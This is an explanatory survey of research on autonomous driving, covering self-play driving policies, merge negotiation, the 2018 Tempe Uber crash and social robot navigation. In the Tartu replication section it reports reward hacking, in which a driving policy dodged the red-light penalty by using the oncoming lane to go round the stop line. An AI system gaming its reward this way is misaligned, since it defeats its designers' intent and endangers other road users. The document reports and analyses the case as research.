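The main evidence for self-play without human data is *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). The team at Apple built a simulator called GIGAFLOW that runs 38,400 small worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. A single network with six million weights controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. It costs under $8,000, based on the team's estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres.

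Each agent earns rewards for reaching its goals and for staying centred in its lane and aligned with it. It loses points for collisions, for running red lights or stop signs, and for accelerating too hard or too abruptly. The simulator weights these terms differently for each agent, which receives its own weights as an input but not its neighbours'. Some agents therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Although all the copies share one network, these differences give the policy practice with drivers it cannot predict. The training program also discards up to 80% of its samples, those from which the policy would learn least, so that uneventful driving does not dominate the training data.

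The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on three public benchmarks without further training. On Waymax, which starts from recorded Waymo scenes, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a programmed vehicle drove into the policy's car, or the scene began with road users already overlapping.

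In a longer test, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres for American drivers, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the other road users in the test were also running the GIGAFLOW policy. The test measured how rarely copies hit each other, which is what the training optimised, and gives little indication of how often the policy would hit a person.

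GIGAFLOW's self-play policy drove well on the nuPlan benchmark, which includes cities where people drive on the left and cities where they drive on the right. This result is consistent with the left-or-right argument, because the policy probably did not have to learn which side to use through self-play. The engineers supplied the convention by giving the policy a map of the lanes and rewarding it for following them.

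Researchers disagree about how much the reward's designers supplied. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, while Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in it and describe such rewards as brittle and laborious to design. Eugene Vinitsky of New York University co-wrote both papers. The terms are simple, but most of the rules of the road among them are there because someone thought to include them. No term covers letting another car merge or going when someone waves.

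Later papers raise other doubts. *SHRED* (2026) notes that GIGAFLOW's pedestrians and cyclists move according to the same equations as its cars. It trains the three groups with separate equations, rewards and goals. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy that practised with up to ten copies of itself did about as well on average as one that controlled a single car in the same simulator, even though it had twice as many training updates. Practice against copies may therefore matter less than GIGAFLOW's results suggest, at least on benchmarks whose traffic follows fixed rules.

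### A replication attempt in Tartu

Researchers at the University of Tartu want to run a self-play policy on a real car in their city. For *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed GIGAFLOW's recipe in PufferDrive, an open-source simulator, on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. They trained two networks of different designs, each about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's.

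| Benchmark | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV (CARLA) | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 (CARLA) | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

All scores are out of 100. The three CARLA scores combine how much of a route the car completes with penalties for infractions. The comparison isn't a strict test of GIGAFLOW, because the Tartu Transformer trained on only 57 years of driving and had never seen the CARLA maps, whereas GIGAFLOW trained on variants of them. The Transformer was broadly similar to GIGAFLOW in collisions with vehicles and pedestrians. Most of the points it lost were for breaking traffic rules and not finishing routes, and Sisask and colleagues watched recordings to find out why.

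The team first reviewed 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, there was no other vehicle at the junction that the policy had to deal with. In 24%, the policy did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the line. In the remaining 14%, about 16 cases, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. Much of this happened because the reward contained no penalty for crossing a stop line. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are much more common in the city, so the team treated every such line as a yield line. From collision penalties alone, the policy learned to stop when another vehicle was coming, but the law requires it to stop at a stop sign even when the road is clear.

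The Transformer had 110 red-light violations, about 84% of them because the Tartu simulator and CARLA define a violation differently. The Tartu simulator penalises a car that touches the stop line while the light is red, but CARLA also counts a car that has passed the line and is not fully inside the junction when the light changes.

The other 16% were reward hacking, which means collecting the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In the Tartu simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. The policy avoided the penalty by using the oncoming lane to drive round the end of the line. Sisask and colleagues were surprised that GIGAFLOW had hardly any red-light violations, because as far as they can tell it modelled traffic lights in much the same way. They suggest a further penalty for driving through the junction on red, which would close this loophole.

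They also built test scenes on the Tartu map to see which rules the Transformer had learned without a specific reward. It turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 scenes, although it often changed lanes only one to three seconds before a left turn.

In 63 junction scenes, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed to collide if neither slowed down. The policy controlled both cars, and they never collided. But the car on the main road gave way in 59% of scenes and the car on the side road in only 41%. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene. The two copies shared some way of settling who goes first, which seems to have had nothing to do with the stop line. The policy therefore looks safe when tested against a copy, but it would often pull out in front of a human driver on the main road who expects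 the side road to wait.

At crosswalks, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind them in 71% and cut in front in 15%. Passing close behind a pedestrian avoids a collision, and therefore a penalty, but many pedestrians would find it alarming.

The training data also show how much the policy depended on other drivers. As in GIGAFLOW, each agent had its own weight for the collision penalty, drawn between 0 and 1. Agents with a weight below 0.1, which were barely penalized for crashing, took part in 49% of all collisions, although only about 19% of pairs of agents include one. Raising the other driver's weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues infer that both drivers must cooperate to avoid a collision. In CARLA, their policy sometimes pulled out to overtake when a car was coming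 the other way. Both cars braked in time, but neither then made room for the other, so they stayed where they were.

Extra penalties could fix some of these faults, but Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general way to detect automatically whether a car yielded at a line. They suggest combining self-play with human data, as others had recently done.

### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues call their method spiced self-play, because a small amount of human data changes the result the way a pinch of spice changes a stew. They first train an ordinary imitation policy, the anchor, on as little as ten minutes of recordings, and then freeze it. Next they train a new policy from scratch by self-play, with a simple reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The training program minimises

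loss = L_PPO + λ × average KL(anchor ‖ policy).

L_PPO is the loss of proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The second term is the penalty for departing from the anchor, and λ sets its strength. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds up over all possible actions

anchor's probability × ln(anchor's probability ÷ policy's probability).

Take the two cars on the narrow road again, and suppose the anchor keeps right with a probability of 0.95. For a policy that keeps right with a probability of 0.99, the divergence is

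0.95 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.99) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.04.

For a policy that keeps left with a probability of 0.99, the same calculation gives about 4.18, a hundred times as much. These policies earn the same reward when they drive among copies, so only the penalty distinguishes them. The anchor doesn't have to drive well for this to work. The finished policies had far better results than their anchors.

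The test used 10,000 nine-second scenes from Waymo's recordings. The policy drove one car, and everyone else repeated their recorded movements. In a separate test, copies of the policy drove every vehicle.

| Human driving used | Method | At-fault collisions among replayed humans (%) | Off the road among replayed humans (%) | Collisions among copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Self-play | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
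| 10 minutes | Spiced self-play | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 30 minutes | Spiced self-play | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 hours | Spiced self-play | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 30 hours | Spiced self-play | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 52 days | Imitation (SMART) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 6.1 |

With 30 minutes of human data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds, to less than half the rate of SMART with the full dataset. More data did not clearly reduce collisions further, since the differences between 0.6%, 0.7% and 0.8% are within the margin of error. The policies with human data left the road about twice as often as plain self-play. The combined rate of both failures fell from 2.7% to 1.8% with three hours of data, a smaller improvement than in collisions alone.

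The crashes also became milder with human data. The share of at-fault collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which serious injuries become much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. This is partly because reinforcement learning usually values a reward less the later it arrives, which trains a plain self-play policy to finish quickly. That policy finished its scenes in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for the spiced version, which kept larger gaps, cut in less and yielded at junctions.

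The figure of 30 minutes does not include the recorded data used to set up the practice scenes. Every scene took its road layout, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings. Even the policy in the first row began each scene where a person had been driving, usually in the correct lane of an American road, with a destination that a person had reached. The scenes therefore reflected part of the local convention before self-play began.

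### Anchors from a larger model and from another city

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) had earlier anchored self-play to a large imitation model trained on Waymo's recordings. Their method, SPACeR, also penalises divergence, but measures it in the opposite direction, from the policy to the imitation model. This mainly penalises taking actions that people rarely take, whereas the spiced version mainly penalises dropping actions that people often take.

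SPACeR scored 0.741 on a standard realism measure, which compares simulated movements with recorded ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain self-play scored 0.710, and the best imitation model scored 0.766. SPACeR's network was about one-fiftieth the size of the imitation model's and ran about ten times as many scenes per second. The quality of the reference model mattered little. One that scored only 0.636 still produced a policy that scored 0.732, which supports Cornelisse and colleagues' finding that a rough idea of human driving is enough.

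Chang and colleagues also warn against trusting the score too much. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park, while their policy drove straight on and received a lower score for it, even though this was legal and safe. When faulty sensor data made a recorded car appear to collide, policies that repeated the collision scored better.

NOMAD applies the idea to a driving policy transferred to a new country. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained an imitation policy on recordings from Boston and tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where people drive on the left. The policy reached its destination in 42% of scenes. In one scene, two cars controlled by the policy each drifted to the right and met head-on after 3.3 seconds.

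The researchers then let the policy practise against copies of itself on the Singapore map, with a penalty for departing from how it drove in Boston. They used speed limits and typical traffic density but no recordings of Singapore drivers. Success rose to over 90%, and the cars kept left, which was possible because the map's lanes have a direction and the simulator placed cars and destinations to match. Self-play from scratch on the same map reached 99% success, but the cars moved much less like human-driven ones, mostly in speed and acceleration.

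Driving on the wrong side was a small part of the problem. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore map so that the Boston policy could keep right, its success rate rose by less than two percentage points. Most of NOMAD's gain came from staying on the road, since failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9% of scenes. Singapore's lanes are often narrower than Boston's, and the Boston policy drifted out of them.

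NOMAD also tests directly whether policies from separate training runs clash. Wang and colleagues trained five policies separately and let them drive together in every combination. The policies succeeded as often with policies from other runs as with copies of themselves, for instance 92.7% of the time in both cases at one stage of training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the common anchor, which kept all five runs near the same habits. Those habits came from Boston, so the result shows that the policies are compatible with each other but leaves open whether they are compatible with drivers in Singapore. Wang and colleagues also say that a map cannot capture local driving culture.

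### Replayed drivers do not react

All these claims of human compatibility are based on simulated people. If the policy edges forward at a four-way stop to claim its turn, a replayed driver won't wait or wave it through. If it brakes for no apparent reason, the replayed car behind drives into it, and under the scoring rules the collision is usually that car's fault. A replay can show that a policy fits into the gaps that people left for someone else, but not whether people would have understood what the policy was about to do.

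Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies directly against recordings of human drivers. These policies had the lowest at-fault rate among replayed humans (0.2–0.3%) but a higher collision rate among copies (0.8–1.2%). A policy can evidently learn to avoid traffic that never responds without learning to deal with traffic that does. Conversely, NOMAD's success rate fell when replayed drivers replaced the copies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned to rely on others making room when it merged.

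The remaining error rates are high. An at-fault collision in 0.6% of nine-second scenes works out to one every 25 minutes, although Waymo's scenes are busier than average driving and some of the crashes may have been unavoidable. In the 200 hardest scenes, the rate was between 2.1% and 2.8%. Most of these policies also receive a clean list of nearby objects. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), earlier self-play results for driving all depended on such lists, and that project is an attempt to train from images instead. Sisask and colleagues assumed perfect detection and say they must add hidden objects and sensor errors before their policy can drive in Tartu.

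None of these teams tested its policy with live human drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues call the transfer to real roads an open question. A study with people in driving simulators would be a safe intermediate step, since a driver who sees the other car hesitate can decide to go first.

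## Predicting and negotiating with other people in traffic

Most driving software first predicts what other people will do and then plans the car's movements, an approach roboticists call predict-then-act. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study of robots moving among people before 2010 relied on it. The forecast doesn't account for how people might respond to the car's plan. This does little harm in light traffic, because most drivers would do the same thing whatever the car did. It matters more in heavy traffic, where a car often can't move until somebody makes room for it.

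### Stuck at the end of the ramp

Suppose a driverless car has six seconds to merge from a ramp into a lane where traffic moves at 10 metres per second, with 20 metres between cars. The car is 5 metres long and its planner wants 2 metres free at each end, so it needs a 9-metre gap. The planner assumes that every other driver will stay within 1 metre per second of their present speed. After t seconds, the car ahead of the gap may have fallen back by t metres and the car behind it may have moved up by t metres. The space that is certain to be free is therefore

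20 − 2t metres.

After six seconds that leaves 8 metres, one metre too few. Every gap in the line looks the same, so the planner rejects them all and the car stops at the end of the ramp. From a standstill it needs even longer to merge, which shrinks the guaranteed space further.

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) points out that a workable path typically still exists.

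Trautman and Krause argue that uncertainty has little to do with freezing. Even a planner with perfect forecasts can freeze. Suppose the planner on the ramp needs a gap of 9 metres and knows for certain that the other cars will hold 10 metres per second and stay 8 metres apart. It will wait forever. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), however, lists an "uncertainty explosion", in which cautious forecasts together block every path, as one cause of freezing.

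People merge into dense traffic every day because other drivers see the indicator, or the car edging over, and drop back. If a driver slows by 1 metre per second, an 8-metre gap ahead of her grows to 9 metres in one second. A forecast of her motion that ignores the merging car leaves out this response.

### Forecasting everyone at once

The main approach is to forecast the car's own path together with everyone else's. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) describes how a robot can do this among pedestrians. The software estimates the probability of each combination of paths, including the robot's, and picks the most probable one. The robot follows its own path in that combination until the next observation arrives, then recalculates. The model learns from recordings of pedestrians, who usually avoid each other by both giving way a little.

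On the ramp, such a model would assign a high probability to the car edging over while the driver behind slows down. The plan then depends on her slowing down. If the model overestimates how often people make room, the car will try to enter gaps that don't open. The self-play policies trained for Singapore may have had this weakness. A planner can reduce the risk by starting with a reversible movement, such as edging towards the lane line, and waiting to see what the driver does.

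*Frozone* (2020) has the robot work out where it would probably freeze and steer around that area. The robot froze less often than it did with the comparison methods, but the developers concede that they cannot prevent freezing entirely without human cooperation.

### Merging as a game

Game-theoretic planners calculate how a person would respond to the car. They give each driver a reward for things such as progress, comfort and distance from other cars, and assume that everyone chooses the best action for themselves given what the others do.

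In a Stackelberg game, one driver leads and the other follows. The leader works out the follower's best reply to each action it could take, then chooses the action with the best outcome for itself. This model suits a four-way stop, where the first to arrive goes first. At a merge, nobody is clearly the leader. A planner that treats its own car as the leader may calculate that it can always cut in, because the other driver's best reply to a car that has already cut in is to brake.

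Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, treat all drivers as choosing at the same time and look for a Nash equilibrium. They combine the drivers' separate problems into one, using equations that must hold at each driver's best choice, and solve it with standard optimisation software. Letting each driver revise their choice in turn until nobody wants to change could also find an equilibrium, but may take too long for a moving car. The limits that keep the car safe apply throughout.

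If all drivers cared only about their own reward, an oncoming driver would never brake to let someone turn left. Many do, so Schwarting and colleagues add a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how much weight a person gives to someone else's reward. They express it as an angle φ:

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward.

A driver with φ = 0° is egoistic and considers only their own reward. A prosocial driver (45°) weighs both rewards equally, an altruistic driver (90°) considers only the other person's reward, and a competitive driver (−45°) prefers the other person to do badly. In the laboratory studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are egoistic.

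Suppose that letting a car merge costs the driver behind 1 point and gains the merging driver 2. Her utility then changes by

2 sin φ − cos φ,

which is positive when φ is more than about 27°. A prosocial driver makes room and an egoistic one does not. The planner can't observe φ directly, so it calculates how she would drive at several different angles and checks which version best matches what she is doing. If she eases off, 45° fits better than 0°.

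### Ninety-two merges in Los Angeles

Schwarting and colleagues tested the method on 92 merges into congested traffic, recorded on US Highway 101. They compared its forecasts with those of a baseline in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Forecasting method | Squared position error (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|
| Others as lane-keeping obstacles | 1.000 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
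| Game with the best fixed φ for each driver | 0.821 |
| Game with φ updated during the merge | 0.753 |

The game alone reduced the squared error by 5%, and updating φ brought the reduction to 25%, which is a drop of only about 13% in the typical error in metres. The team also estimated human drivers' rewards using data from the same highway, so the result does not show how well the method works on other roads.

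In one merge, the driver in the main lane left no room at first, and the method rated her egoistic. Three seconds later she dropped back, and her rating became more prosocial. Once the other car had merged, she closed the gap and her rating returned to egoistic. Psychologists use social value orientation to describe a fairly stable preference, which is unlikely to change twice in a few seconds. The angle in the model probably also reflects factors missing from the rewards, such as when she noticed the other car. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others, but a driver whose lane is about to end may push in regardless of her character.

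In a simulated merge, the estimate of φ was poor until the two cars began to affect each other, and then quickly approached the true value. A car may therefore have to start negotiating before it can tell what kind of driver it faces. In a simulated left turn, the automated car let two egoistic drivers pass and turned when a third, altruistic driver slowed down. Those drivers followed the same model that the planner used to predict them, but real drivers may not.

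Newer methods often learn these responses from data instead of solving a game on the road. The human-anchored self-play policies of 2025 and 2026 learn them through practice. Other researchers build simulated people who react. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), simulated pedestrians gave way more than 60% of the time when a car was less than 5 metres away and moving faster than 2.5 metres per second, so a planner that practises with them can't count on all of them to wait. The pedestrians were most likely to wait if already slowing down, and more likely to cross if speeding up.

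Research on language models has so far produced more ideas than evidence about this part of driving. A language-model planner receives a description or image of the scene and proposes a manoeuvre, perhaps with reasons. It could in principle draw on written knowledge of how people behave, but it would have to answer quickly enough for moving traffic. *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025) uses a language model for the narrower task of predicting whether drivers will yield at junctions without signals, where traditional models have difficulty capturing the combined effect of many factors. A planner could use such predictions, but they don't test whether a language model can negotiate a merge.

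### The Tempe crash

All these planners can negotiate with a person only if the system recognizes that someone is there. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

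| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No forecast |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
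| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software forecast an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its type. A vehicle's goal, for example, was usually to continue along its lane. Whenever the software changed an object's type, it discarded the past positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no known speed. Unknown objects had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

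Uber's software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The NTSB says the design made no allowance for jaywalking. The software could still have used the woman's speed and direction to predict that she would cross, but only if it had kept recognising her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times by then.

If the system had predicted 2.5 seconds before impact that the pedestrian would continue across the road, the car would have had just enough time to stop. It was travelling at about 20 metres per second, and Uber limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how suddenly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds at its original speed.

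The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid Herzberg within its braking limits. It then waited a second before braking, a delay Uber had introduced because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The design relied on the operator to take over, but she had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

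The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, weak state oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when reclassifying it. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that the new version would have recognised Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. That shows at most that Uber had fixed this failure, since its engineers knew exactly what the software had to recognise.

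### What a stop means to the person at the kerb

A car also communicates through its movements, whether or not its engineers intend it to. To study this, Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed from the back seats of self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of the scenes.

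A family of four is waiting to cross a residential street with no crosswalk. The car slows down, and the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway for 11 seconds. When the family steps into the road, the car starts to move, and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat winds down the window and shouts an apology.

A human driver who moved as the car did would have seemed to offer to let the family cross, ignore their refusal and then withdraw the offer as they accepted it. Each movement might have been reasonable on its own. Slowing near people at the kerb is prudent, and so is stopping if they may step out. After 11 seconds without movement, the software may have predicted that the family would not cross, while the family had concluded that the car was waiting for them.

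Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, says that the cars in his recordings most often responded to unusual situations by stopping. A misplaced traffic cone, or another driver who was slow to enter a four-way stop, was sometimes enough to stop them. At a four-way stop, other drivers may take the car's stopping as an invitation to go, while the car is still waiting for one of them to move.

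Brown and his colleagues suggest designing movements that people can interpret, using gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. A driver can leave a larger gap to offer someone a place, or move towards the lane line to ask for one. The software would also have to notice when someone has accepted or refused. The videos show how misunderstandings unfold, but not how common they are, because enthusiasts chose what to film and upload.

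People in traffic often adapt to the machine. *Stopping Aside* (Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz, 2023) uses video from a self-driving shuttle trial to show how pedestrians step aside, stop and let the shuttle pass. A vehicle may therefore look good at sharing space when the people around it are making most of the adjustments.

When two driverless cars get in each other's way, there may be no person to resolve the situation. On 6 December 2025, two Waymo cars apparently touched on a residential street in San Francisco and stopped, blocking the road and trapping a third, according to CarExpert. InsideEVs presents the incident as an example of a situation that calls for the informal negotiation people manage easily. One human driver would probably have reversed to clear the road, though after a collision both might have stayed where they were.

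### How assertive should a car be?

A car that gives way whenever it is in doubt is easy to exploit. An article in Scientific American predicts that pedestrians will soon work out that automated cars are programmed not to hit them, and that traffic could become chaotic as a result. Pedestrians who step out in front of a human driver save a few seconds but take a risk, since the driver may be distracted or unwilling to stop. If the car always stops, they save the time without the risk. The prediction assumes that people trust the car to detect them, which the Tempe crash gives them some reason to doubt.

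Excessive caution also disrupts traffic. Following drivers don't expect a car to brake for no visible reason. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of crashes involving automated cars in California, which found that another driver had rear-ended the automated car in 57% of them. In their model, engineers can make a car more or less assertive by choosing its φ. The researchers suggest a prosocial setting for a cooperative car and a more competitive one during merges.

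Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", its product manager Chris Ludwick said in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco, because overly passive cars become disruptive. One frequent passenger had been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as human drivers do. The passenger said they now manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass alarmingly close to other cars.

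Not everyone welcomed the change. One pedestrian said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. Police in San Bruno pulled over another after it made an illegal U-turn, and one resident had heard of a car rolling through a stop sign. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. These anecdotes don't reveal what caused each incident. The U-turn, for example, could have come from a deliberate trade-off, human examples in the training data, or a failure to detect the sign prohibiting it.

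Imitation learning can reproduce violations, such as rolling through stop signs, if most recorded drivers commit them. The recordings don't show which habits help traffic flow and which only save the driver time by putting others at risk. Engineers can remove the bad examples or add a rule that requires a full stop, but they first have to decide which habits to keep.

Even before this, Waymo's cars could be too timid at a stop sign but too pushy at a crosswalk. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, summarises a report by Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler, who found that the cars often failed to yield at a marked crosswalk near his home. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* quotes Fowler saying he documented more than a dozen cases in a week, some while he stood on a small median halfway across. He recorded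 only one crosswalk, so his count doesn't give a rate for the city.

### Customs that change from one junction to the next

Predicting what people will do in traffic is difficult partly because their habits vary from place to place. In Pittsburgh, drivers often let the first oncoming car turn left before them when the light changes to green, a custom known as the Pittsburgh left. A car that waits for the right of way there may confuse the driver who is holding back for it. If it tried a Pittsburgh left in a city without the custom, it would pull out in front of oncoming drivers who don't intend to wait.

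How often drivers yield to pedestrians can vary just as much within a single state. *Identifying built environment factors influencing driver yielding behavior at unsignalized intersections* (2023) recorded whether drivers in Minnesota yielded to people waiting to cross at junctions without signals. At two of the junctions, no drivers yielded during the study, and at some, pedestrians waited for almost a minute. Drivers yielded more often at marked crosswalks, to groups, around noon and at junctions with more bus stops. They yielded less often on roads with more lanes and where trees hid the person waiting. These are correlations, so junctions with more bus stops may simply be places where drivers are used to seeing pedestrians.

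A forecast based on the state average would therefore overestimate how often drivers stop at some junctions and underestimate it at others. Copying local drivers more precisely would improve the forecasts, but it would also teach the car never to stop for a pedestrian at the two junctions where nobody yielded.

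## Robots among pedestrians and in homes

Local habits matter even more on pavements and in shopping centres, where no lanes or signals direct people. Roboticists call moving acceptably through such places social robot navigation. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) says that a robot does this well if it reaches its destination and adjusts its behaviour so that the people and robots around it are no worse off.

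### What changes without lanes

Unlike most cars, a robot on the pavement has no kerb between it and pedestrians, so it has to choose how close to come. People instinctively respect each other's personal space, which Francis and colleagues illustrate with two rings around a person, "intimate" at 0.45 metres and "personal" at 1.2 metres. The acceptable distance depends on the culture, the place and the robot's job. A robot may pass closer in a narrow corridor, and a hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can put speed before politeness.

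Free space can also be socially off limits. Two people talking may leave room for a robot between them, but driving through would interrupt the conversation. A robot that moves into a gap in a queue is cutting in. At a doorway, two people may both wait or both step forward, as drivers do at a four-way stop. Francis and colleagues suggest that a robot should sometimes take the initiative, for instance by inviting someone to enter a lift first.

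For *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2021), Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues showed 116 people in the United States and Canada sketches of a self-driving golf cart in a shopping centre or airport. About half imagined walking near the cart and the rest riding in it. Both groups wanted the cart to follow people walking in its direction rather than open a new path through a crowd moving both ways. They felt that slowing down or stopping was safer than swerving when a pedestrian crossed in front. When a child was running about, they rated a full stop as safer and more intelligent than steering around the child.

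When the cart was stuck behind a pedestrian, the passengers mostly wanted it to wait, but the pedestrians mostly said they would move aside. Many of the pedestrians said this was because they disliked being followed or feared being hit, so a robot that gets through because people step aside may still be frightening them.

These were reactions to drawings, and the survey warns that real encounters may differ. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (Wang and Worrall, 2024) instead examines video of people meeting a small, manually driven vehicle in places without imposed traffic rules. Some pedestrians adjusted their path, and others went out of their way to help.

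A wheelchair user may not be able to move aside for a robot. On a pavement 1.5 metres wide, a wheelchair 0.7 metres wide and a robot 0.6 metres wide leave only 20 centimetres to spare. If there is no ramp nearby, the wheelchair user can't leave the pavement, so the robot has to wait somewhere wider or back up.

### Putting a cost on coming close

The oldest way to program this behaviour is to make paths near people expensive. The software takes in a map, the positions of people and some numbers that engineers chose by hand, and it puts out the path with the lowest total cost. A simple version is

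cost = metres travelled + w × metres travelled within 1.2 metres of a person,

where w is the penalty for each metre spent in someone's personal space.

Suppose a robot has to travel 10 metres, and halfway along a person is standing 0.4 metres to one side of the straight line. The direct path spends 2.26 metres inside the person's space. With w = 2, this adds 4.5 to the path's length, for a total of 14.5. Swinging out by 0.85 metres avoids the space and gives a total of 10.1, so the robot goes round. If a wall blocks that detour and the only alternative is a 16-metre route through another corridor, the robot squeezes past the person. With w = 3, the total for squeezing past is 16.8, so the robot takes the longer route. If the engineers had forbidden it to enter personal space and there were no other route, it would stop, which is the freezing robot problem.

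A rule that keeps a robot outside a circle around each person does not account for groups. If two people are talking 3 metres apart, their circles leave a free strip 0.6 metres wide between them, and a small robot may drive through it. Engineers can penalise routes that pass between people in conversation, but the software then has to recognise a conversation. Queues, doorways and children each need a further rule. Golchoubian and colleagues describe a 2009 system that treated keeping to the right of a hallway as a constraint, and a 2017 one that built the local passing side into the reward for reinforcement learning. Participants in their own study were most worried about a cart approaching from behind, so a robot should probably leave more space behind a person.

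### Copying a human operator

With imitation learning, a robot can learn the unwritten rules of moving through crowds from human demonstrations, so engineers don't have to write each rule themselves. SCAND, a dataset that researchers at the University of Texas at Austin released in 2022, contains 8.7 hours of people steering a wheeled robot and a four-legged robot through crowds by remote control. A policy trained on it converts sensor readings into a speed and a direction.

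The recordings can contain habits that nobody thought to write down. Golchoubian and colleagues mention a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by observing pedestrians. But a policy trained on one campus learns that campus's customs, and a few hours of recordings contain few running children or blocked wheelchair users. The commands also don't record why the operator gave them. If she stops near a doorway, she may be letting someone out or just checking the route.

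*Narrate2Nav* (2025) trains a network on camera images, motion commands and text describing the social situation. The trained network saves time by turning what the robot observes into movement without first writing out its reasoning. It did 52.94% better overall than the next best method on recordings from an unseen dataset, and 41.67% better in real-world tests. These relative gains don't measure how often the robot still crowded people.

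### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and a question as input and produces a text answer. If the image shows two people facing each other in a corridor, the answer might be that they are talking and that the robot should pass behind one of them. Because the model was trained on text and images from the internet, it can interpret queues and conversations to some extent without any demonstrations from the robot.

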